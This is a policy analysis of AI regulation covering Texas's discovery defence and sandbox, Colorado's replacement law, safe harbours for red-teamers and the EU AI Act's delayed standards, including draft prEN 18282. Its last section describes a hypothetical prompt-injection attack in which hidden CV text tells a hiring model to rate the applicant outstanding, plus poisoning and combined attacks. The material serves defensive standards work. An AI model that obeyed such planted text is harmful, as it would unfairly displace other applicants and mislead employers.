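Suppose a company offers a homework chatbot in Texas. Its red team finds that users can get the chatbot to encourage self-harm by setting up a role-play.

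If the flaw exists only in an unreleased version, the state cannot collect a penalty, because the act exempts systems that nobody has deployed. If the flaw is in the live product, the company has probably not violated the act, since nobody aimed to encourage self-harm. The discovery defence matters only if the attorney general argues that the company did intend to encourage it. For instance, internal messages might show that managers kept a morbid character because it held teenagers' attention.

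The act doesn't say which documents a company needs for the discovery defence, but the company would normally have to prove it. It would want a dated report that gives the version tested, the prompts and replies, who ran the test and when managers learned of the result, and a record of the fix and a repeat test. To use the 60-day cure period, it must also change its internal policies to prevent a repeat and send the attorney general a written statement that it has cured the violation, with documents showing how. If it does all this within the 60 days, the state cannot sue it under the act.

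The act gives individuals no right to sue, but a parent could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, demand the red-team report and use it to show that the company knew of the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to put less in writing, which would undermine the purpose of the safe harbour.

The discovery defence applies only to actions under the AI act, and Texas can also sue developers under other statutes. In October 2026 Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and aided mass shooters. Those harms closely resemble the ones the AI act addresses, but Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the alleged breaches as violations of consumer protection laws. Paxton also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new OpenAI models (Klibanoff,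 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*), which is stricter than anything in the AI act. A Democrat, Nathan Johnson, won the November election to succeed Paxton, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*, so enforcement priorities may change.

### The sandbox

The act also creates a regulatory sandbox, which could lower barriers more than the defence does. A participant may test an AI system on the Texas market for up to 36 months without a state licence or registration it would otherwise need, and the state can extend the test for good cause. For example, a start-up could try out a system whose advice normally requires a professional licence. Participants need approval from the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, and from whichever agency regulates their line of business. Their application must describe the system's effects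 on consumers, privacy and public safety, and include a plan for dealing with harm.

During the test, the state may not punish a participant for breaking a waived rule, but it cannot waive the act's own bans. Each participant must submit a quarterly report with performance metrics, an update on how the system mitigates risks, and feedback from consumers. The department keeps trade secrets confidential and reports to the legislature every year on the number of participants and the results.

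The private-sector sandbox seems to have had a slow start. Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported in 2026 that the department had begun work with six agencies, but in a separate sandbox for the public sector. The private-sector programme requires consultation with a new AI council, whose members the state had not yet appointed. There is no sign of a private participant. The act also excuses agencies from new duties that the legislature has not funded, although it isn't clear whether that explains the delay.

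Utah is further along, having created a similar programme in 2024. In January 2026 it began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions, with doctors checking the early renewals.

A proposed federal version, the SANDBOX Act, has drawn strong opposition. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". That objection is weaker in Texas, where the relevant licensing agency must agree to each test.

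### Colorado's retreat and the federal order

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence before Texas did, but on stricter terms. The Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so a company could break the law by accident. To use the defence, the company had to discover the violation, cure it, and comply with the NIST framework or a comparable one. Texas adopted much of this wording but dropped the need to cure the violation, and it requires compliance with the framework only when a company discovers the violation through an internal review.

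Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which deals mainly with transparency. From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated tools in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters must tell people that they do. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

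Colorado's legislature has removed the duty of care and the impact assessments. According to LawFuel, it also removed the mandatory risk programmes aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, adds that following the framework or the ISO standard is no longer a legal defence in the state.

Even the narrower law may not be enforceable on time. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the state agreed to delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the resulting court order also covers the replacement and lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still on hold in October, when *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on the state's plans for detailed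 rules.

The federal government had also put pressure on Colorado. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and deny some broadband funding to those states. The order named Colorado's discrimination rule as an example, on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists federal scrutiny among the reasons for the retreat. Federal scrutiny was probably not the main reason, since Polis had criticised the act when he signed it in 2024 and industry had opposed it ever since.

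The order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or a court can, and neither had done so as of June 2026, GLACIS noted. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan draft bill in the House would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States have kept legislating. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful models.

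Texas looks like an unlikely target, because its ban on discrimination applies only to intentional acts. Still, when Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025, he wrote that if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement, he would have agencies act to protect the state's federal funding.

### Outside testers

The Texas defence protects a company that learns of a violation from an outsider's report. It gives the outsider nothing.

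That gap matters because many AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. The company can close the tester's account or threaten to sue. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking statute, penalises unauthorised access to a computer, but it is unsettled how the law applies to someone who only types hostile prompts into a chatbot. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It is also limited to research into security flaws, and a chatbot's racist answers may not count as a security flaw.

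Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of bans and lawsuits discourages research in the public interest. They asked the major developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from legal action, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect the researchers from account suspensions. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because they were underfunded, admitted too narrow a group and were not independent of the companies' interests.

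The response has been partial. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find certain jailbreaks, often through programmes that vet applicants and bind them to confidentiality. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting schemes for companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI red-teaming from the ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from terms of service. The European Union has gone furthest. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. Mills reports that California will certify organisations to verify companies' safety claims, but that certification would not cover individual researchers,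 such as a graduate student who finds a new jailbreak.

### Do safe harbours make systems safer?

The argument for safe harbours is that companies otherwise have a reason not to test their products, because looking hard for faults creates evidence against them and not looking lets them plead ignorance. Protecting companies that test removes part of that deterrent. It also costs the state little, and a small firm can red-team its product without hiring a certifier.

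However, courts can base protection only on evidence they can assess, and they can assess paperwork more easily than safety. Texas sets no minimum for the testing that earns protection, so a few hours of prompting by a novice could qualify as well as a month's work by specialists. Even a serious red team can miss many vulnerabilities if it does not adapt its attacks to the system's defences.

The closest comparison is in cybersecurity law. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity. When the framework changes, companies have a year to comply with the new version, whereas the Texas AI act gives no grace period. Utah, Connecticut and other states later passed their own versions, and in 2025 Texas shielded small businesses with such programmes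 from punitive damages. These laws reward companies more than the AI act does, because they limit what private plaintiffs can win. But there is little evidence on whether they have reduced breaches.

The closest evidence, from data-breach law, is discouraging. Many state laws excuse a company from notifying customers of a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, which is a small safe harbour for one measure. Miller and Tucker, in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), found no fall in publicised data losses at American hospitals that used encryption software, and losses through internal fraud and missing equipment rose. The study is observational and old, and encryption may still have made the lost data useless to thieves. But the study suggests that an organisation can adopt the measure the law rewards and become careless about other protections. A safe harbour for AI would guard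 against this better if it required the company to fix the fault, as Colorado's repealed act did, and to show that the same attack no longer works.

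## The European AI Act: obligations postponed because the standards were late

Texas forbids so little that a developer there can manage without a standard. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires far more and leaves much of the technical detail to standards that did not exist when lawmakers passed it. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply.

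### From a broad duty to a detailed standard

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and facial recognition. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if it serves a safety function and the product needs an independent assessment.

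The company that develops the system and puts it on the market, called the provider, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds for these. EU product law has left such detail to standards bodies since 1985.

For AI, that work fell to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. An annex maps each standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the Official Journal publishes the standard's reference, a provider that follows those clauses gets the presumption of conformity, and an authority that thinks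 the system breaks the law has to prove it.

### A face-recognition company with and without standards

A company might sell software that uses a casino's cameras to spot gamblers who have asked the casino to bar them. Without harmonised standards, the company has to decide for itself how many wrong matches per thousand visitors are acceptable, whose faces to test the software on, and how much effort to expect from someone trying to fool the cameras. It records its reasons in a technical file. It must then have a notified body (an independent assessor approved by a national authority) examine the file and the company's quality management. The assessor may disagree with the company's choices, and the company may not find out until late in the process.

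A company can choose to assess its own system if harmonised standards cover all the requirements for it and the company follows them in full. It checks the software against the standards, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling. If it follows only part of a standard, it needs a notified body to do the assessment. Authorities can still inspect the software and order changes.

Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems such as this one can need an outside assessor. A company that sells software for sorting job applications always assesses its own product, so a standard gives it legal certainty but doesn't change who checks the software. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that if such a law lets a manufacturer do without a notified body by following harmonised standards,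 the manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains high-risk AI.

For the casino software, a standard would make deployment easier by removing an independent check on one of the most sensitive uses of AI. That is worthwhile only if the standard requires about as much as a competent assessor would.

### Three years to the first standard

The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. A revised request in 2025, adapted to the final text of the Act, moved the deadline to the end of August. The two bodies missed both dates.

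The existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management, but the European Commission rejected it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act use fundamentally different concepts of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to the people the organisation's systems could harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

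The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights were also unfamiliar to committees that usually deal with product safety. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes them as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the boards would skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

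This saves months, but a mistake found during the enquiry may still be in the standard when it gains legal force.

The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. By then, almost three years and five months had passed since the first request.

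EN 18286 is a management-process standard that supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act. It covers how a provider governs its AI work, controls a system over its life, keeps documents and maintains consistency. It changes rather little for the casino company, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says it "changes everything". The company now knows what records and procedures authorities expect, but not how accurate its software must be or how well the software must resist attack. It still needs the notified body, because the standard does not cover the requirements for the software itself.

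The other standards include drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), datasets (prEN 18284) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). None appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026. EN 18286 reached it three months after adoption. If another standard were adopted at the end of December and took as long, providers would have about eight months to apply it before the first of the postponed deadlines.

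### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, and obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

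Lawmakers gave missing standards as a main reason for the postponement. They wrote in the preamble that delays to the standards, and to the national bodies meant to supervise and assess AI systems, had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". They argued that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. They added that the Commission should have standards, guidance or other support ready in time for the new dates.

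The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission declared the support available, and no later than December 2027. Duties for Annex I products would have begun twelve months after the declaration, and no later than August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments Parliament adopted in March, and the final law turned the latest possible dates into fixed ones. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the standards may not exist by then. NIST warned in 2019 that a standard can come too late because the market has moved on, but in Europe the standards were late for a legal deadline, which lawmakers could postpone.

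The amendment did not postpone the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, and it added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also kept the duties that developers of general-purpose models have had since August 2025.

The delay will affect some systems long after 2027. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Most AI products change too often to keep this exemption for long, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid improvements that count as significant.

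### Did companies need the extra time?

The casino company might have been unable to meet the original deadline, however good its software was. Without harmonised standards, it needed an assessment by a notified body that a member state had designated under the Act, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that designate these bodies. The amendment tries to ease a similar shortage of assessors for products by letting notified bodies that already assess them under other laws also assess the AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months.

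The maker of the hiring tool was in a better position, because it could have tested its software, used whatever international standards and guidance existed, and defended its choices to the authorities. That would have been expensive, and the company might have had to redo much of the work when the European standards came out. Large companies can afford this more easily than a start-up with ten employees. Most companies on the Annex III list likewise faced a duty that was expensive and uncertain but possible to meet.

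Data protection law and the bans on discrimination still give people some protection during the delay. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool can sue the employer, but she would first have to know that the employer used such a tool. The Act requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and to tell workers before using one in the workplace, but lawmakers postponed these duties along with the technical ones.

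This is the weakest part of the case for the delay, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell someone that it uses software to sort applications. Some of the employer's other duties do depend on the provider. For example, an employer cannot follow instructions for human oversight that the provider has not yet written. Lawmakers could have postponed those duties and let the duties to inform people start in August 2026. Colorado's new law requires similar notices from January 2027.

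The Commission could also have filled the gap with common specifications. These are its own technical rules, which Article 41 lets it adopt when standards are late or inadequate, and they also carry a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt any, preferred to consider guidance, and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. There are good reasons to prefer a committee's work, including its wider technical expertise, and the Commission might not have been quicker. But it could have tried for one or two of the ten areas, such as logging, where the technical questions are relatively simple.

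### Industry's weight and civil society's access

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

The Commission replied that translating the law into technical specifications requires people who know the industry. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would bar anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since an engineer can disclose who employs her and still help draft a rule on accuracy.

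Secrecy makes the dispute about numbers hard to resolve. A survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" may include consultants with industry clients. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent. When participants use information from meetings, the committee's code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

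Civil society does have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this work through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The grants have to cover all their work on European standards, of which AI is a small part.

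Only the national standards bodies can vote on a standard, so none of these organisations can. They can comment, but the emergency measures weaken comments made during the enquiry, when people outside the committee first see a full draft. Choosing a small drafting group from experts who are already active also favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start. CEN and CENELEC point out that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. Both points are true, but a late comment has less effect if the committee can leave it for the next version.

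### Paywalls and the Malamud ruling

Standards bodies usually sell their documents, which helps fund their work. The price hardly matters to a company that spends millions on a product, but it is an obstacle for a job applicant who wants to know what the law requires of the software that rejected her.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The ruling is informally named after Carl Malamud, who founded one of them, Public.Resource.Org. Euronews (2024) reported that the judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure, even though copyright protected the texts. The court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must have access to the law.

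Under the ruling, the Commission can no longer refuse a request for a harmonised standard on the grounds it gave in that case, but CEN and CENELEC do not have to put their standards online free of charge. In the Commission's view, the ruling applies only once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. On that reading, it has covered EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but does not cover the drafts, minutes and expert contributions for all the other standards. The Commission also argues that it must refuse requests for these papers because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

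That distinction is legally defensible, since a draft binds nobody, but it is less satisfactory in practice because people can influence a standard only while it is a draft. Even the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to widen participation, describes ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

### Should a technical committee decide questions of rights?

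Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the experience the employer asks for. One hiring tool invites exactly those 80 people to interview. It makes no errors by the employer's criterion, but it invites men at a much higher rate. Another tool invites 40 men and 40 women, but it passes over ten men who have the experience and invites ten women who do not. Engineers can specify how to measure both kinds of inequality, but they have no technical reason to prefer one tool to the other. The choice depends on what equal treatment means and whether the experience requirement is itself fair.

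In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical choices. She noted that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies.

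The Commission responds that elected legislators wrote the requirements and that it checks every standard against them. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or draft. Before publishing a reference to a standard, the Commission reviews whether the standard offers the level of protection the Act requires. Its checklist covers whether tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices or interprets the law. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it.

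These checks can catch a standard that clearly falls short of the Act. They are less useful when the Act does not address the question, as with the two hiring tools. A committee that follows the instruction not to interpret the law may require each provider to choose a measure of fairness and write down its reasons, but providers make that choice with even less public scrutiny than the committee would. It would be better for committees to standardise the measurements and for the Commission to set any limits that involve rights, through guidance or common specifications that the public can comment on.

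### The Ombudsman's decision

The inquiry lasted 14 months. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitored JTC 21, but raised the question of whether the public interest required access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Malamud ruling had left that question open, deciding only that the public interest required access to finished standards.

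Anjinho closed the case on 25 November and announced the outcome two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found no maladministration. According to the summary in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviewed the substance of their standards, and was working to involve civil society more.

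The Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that the process for designing rules this important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her suggestions are not binding. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it writes the requests for standards and pays for part of the work, and it could make either conditional on committees publishing their experts' affiliations.

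### Sandboxes and tests in the real world

The Act also makes it easier to test AI before it goes on sale in two ways, neither of which depends on harmonised standards. The first is the regulatory sandbox. The maker of the hiring tool could agree a plan with a national authority, develop and test the tool under the authority's supervision, and get advice on what the Act requires. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. The company can use the report to help show that it complies, but the report does not create a presumption of conformity.

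The Texas sandbox waives licences, while the European one mainly removes the threat of fines. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not have to pay administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes others. A small company that doesn't know how to interpret "appropriate" accuracy may find the authority's advice more valuable than the protection from fines, at least until the standards arrive.

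A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must first approve its test plan. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six. The people involved must generally give informed consent and can withdraw. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An employer could, for instance, run the hiring tool on real applications while recruiters still make the decisions.

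Until 2026 these rules covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. The amendment extends them to products such as medical devices and lifts. It also lets member states allow similar tests for products that the Act mostly leaves to other laws, such as cars and aircraft, if they first adopt safeguards and notify the Commission. Companies that test in the real world as part of a sandbox can now use a single plan. The Commission's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the whole EU, mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with priority for smaller companies.

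The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. There seems to be no public count of how many are operating. Spain started early and chose twelve high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, but a pilot of that size can help only a few of the companies that will have to comply in December 2027.

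## The draft European standard for AI cybersecurity (prEN 18282)

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Article 15(5) is much closer to objective 2(d) of the 2019 American order than anything in the Texas act is, but it sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

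A working group of JTC 21 is drafting *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, May 2026), which should fill in the detail of Article 15(5)'s requirements. Once the standard is harmonised, AI systems that meet it will be presumed to conform with those requirements.

DIN, the German standards institute, sells the full draft from €149.80. A free sample contains the introduction, the scope, most of the definitions and a detailed table of contents. Clauses 5 to 12 contain the requirements. The sample gives only their titles and page numbers, but these reveal a good deal about how the standard would work.

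The draft covers only attacks specific to AI. It leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as preventing the theft of an administrator's password, to other standards. It also sets up no separate system for managing risk, so a provider feeds its findings into the risk management that the Act already requires.

### From circumstances to risks

Suppose a company sells employers a tool built on a large language model. The tool reads each CV and scores it out of 100, and a recruiter interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants. One applicant adds a line to her CV in white text on a white background, telling the model to rate her as outstanding. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the CV.

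A general clause explains how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate. Under clause 6, the provider then considers the circumstances in which the system operates. In this case, anyone can send the tool a document, and recruiters rarely open low-scoring CVs. Clause 6 also covers the assets that need protection, and an annex lists those specific to AI. The company would probably list the model, its standing instructions, its training data, the applicants' personal details and the scores.

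The next two clauses cover vulnerabilities (clause 7), which are weaknesses, and threats (clause 8), which could exploit them. This tool has at least two weaknesses. Its file converter passes on text that human readers can't see, and the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence and cannot reliably tell them apart. The most likely attacker is an applicant who has copied a line from social media, which takes no technical skill. A more capable attacker might try to make the tool reveal other people's CVs.

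The provider then judges which risks matter and which it can accept (clause 9). That judgment depends on whose losses the provider counts. The draft uses the Act's general definition of risk, which covers any kind of harm, but a note to the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk refers to "harm to an organization". If a mediocre candidate gets an interview, the employer loses little, but the candidate displaced may miss out on a job. A provider that looked only at the employer's losses could therefore rate the risk as minor. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of a similar mismatch, and the committee should fix this one before publication.

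### Five threats and five kinds of measure

Clause 10, on measures, is the longest. For each of the five threats in Article 15(5), it has a heading for each of the five kinds of measure, 25 in all.

| Threat | What it means in the draft | How it could affect the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the data the model learns from, or data it retrieves while running | An attacker slips hundreds of fake CVs into the training data, all from one college and all marked "hired" |
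| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates the model itself, its training process or a ready-made component | The company downloads a free language model with a hidden trigger word |
| Evasion | An attacker alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | An applicant rewords a CV until the model misjudges it |
| Confidentiality attack | An attacker extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | Repeated queries reveal a past applicant's details |
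| Model flaw | A weakness in design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits | The company has set up the model to obey text in any document |

The white text example shows how the kinds of measure differ. To prevent the attack, the company could turn each page into an image and let the model read only what is visible. To detect it, software could compare the visible words with those in the file and flag any difference. The company should not automatically reject flagged CVs, because scanned CVs often contain an invisible text layer and accessible documents include descriptions for screen readers. To respond, it might withhold the score and send the CV to a recruiter. To resolve the problem, it would repair the converter and rescore everyone who applied in that round.

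Control, as the draft uses the term, limits the consequences of attacks over time. The company could restrict the model to returning a score. If an attacker's instruction worked, it would then improve one applicant's ranking but could not open other people's files or send an email.

This attack's place in the grid is less clear. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as noise added to a photograph. A hidden paragraph of instructions does not fit that definition well, but it does fit the broader definition of evasion. The draft defines indirect prompt injection separately and mentions documents as one route. It places threats to generative models in their own clause, 10.6.

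That clause fills less than two pages, compared with about eleven for the grid, and has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. Providers of language-model tools can also use the grid, but the clause written for them is the least detailed. This is probably due in part to the law's list, whose core dates from the Commission's proposal of April 2021, more than a year before the term "prompt injection" came into use.

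### Testing

Clause 11 has separate tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm, followed by composite and red-team testing. The composite tests presumably combine attacks. For example, a red team might hide an instruction in a CV to make a CV-scoring tool reveal its scoring rules, then use those rules to write a second CV that scores 100 without any hidden text. A tester who tried each attack alone could miss this combination.

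A subclause on "life cycle triggers" governs when a provider must test again, but its wording is behind the paywall. The Act already requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Smaller changes can also affect security, and some are outside the provider's control. The hiring company may rent its language model from a larger firm that updates it without much notice, and a malicious instruction that failed last week may work after the update. A researcher may also publish a new attack, which makes the tool less secure even though nobody has changed it. A sound rule would cover both cases as well as the provider's own updates.

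Another subclause covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box test, the tester knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the outputs. An applicant usually learns even less, only whether she got an interview, but she could practise at home on a similar model, or on the same one if the company built its tool on a model that anyone can download. If the provider assumes that attackers know little, its product will do better in the test without being any safer.

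### Does the draft set a pass mark?

The acceptance criteria are in clause 11.9. The public text contains no numerical threshold, and the draft almost certainly leaves the number to the provider. The clause fills only part of one page, which is probably too little room for a table of limits for different systems and attacks, and a single limit for hiring tools, medical devices and border cameras would make little sense.

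The draft's principles also give providers discretion. When a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft aims for appropriate and proportionate resilience and does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

According to its scope, however, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. Objective criteria need not set the same number for every system. The standard could, for instance, require the provider to fix its limit before it sees the test results. The sample does not show whether the draft does anything like this, and that is the most important question it leaves open.

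A provider that sets a strict limit still has to run enough tests to know whether it has met it. Suppose the hiring company tries 100 hidden instructions and none works. If the attempts are independent and resemble those of real applicants, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the attack success rate is below about 3 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97 to the power of 100, or roughly 5 per cent. If 10,000 people apply and one in 20 hides an instruction, a 3 per cent success rate means 15 successful attacks, which could take most of the 20 interviews. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 attempts without a success.

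The last clause of the procedure covers documentation of the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, as well as the instructions for use. The Act requires those instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. An employer could therefore ask two suppliers for their figures, but could compare them only if both suppliers used the same attacks.

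### ETSI's baseline standard

Providers who don't want to wait can use EN 304 223, a finished European standard that is free to download. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) developed out of a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and it divides the duties among developers, the organisations that operate the system and those that look after the data.

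EN 304 223 is broader than prEN 18282. It applies to AI systems intended for deployment, whether or not they are high-risk, and includes conventional precautions such as access controls. It addresses threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. AI News reports that the standard treats a major update, such as retraining on new data, as a new version that needs fresh security tests. Companies that give customers direct access to a model through a programming interface must also take steps such as limiting the number of requests, to prevent people from copying the model by querying it.

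The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, also sets no maximum attack success rate. Following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that will. An employer can still write EN 304 223 into a contract, which would at least oblige the company supplying its hiring tool to test the tool before release and after each major update. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has also published a cybersecurity guide with a chapter on adversarial attacks. The guide is a useful indication of what one authority expects, but following it creates no presumption of conformity either.

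### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It covers products such as browsers, password managers and connected door locks, as well as cloud services that support a product's functions, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. If the employer installs the hiring tool as an application, both laws apply to it, and the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the part that runs on the provider's servers. A tool that runs entirely on a website probably falls outside that act.

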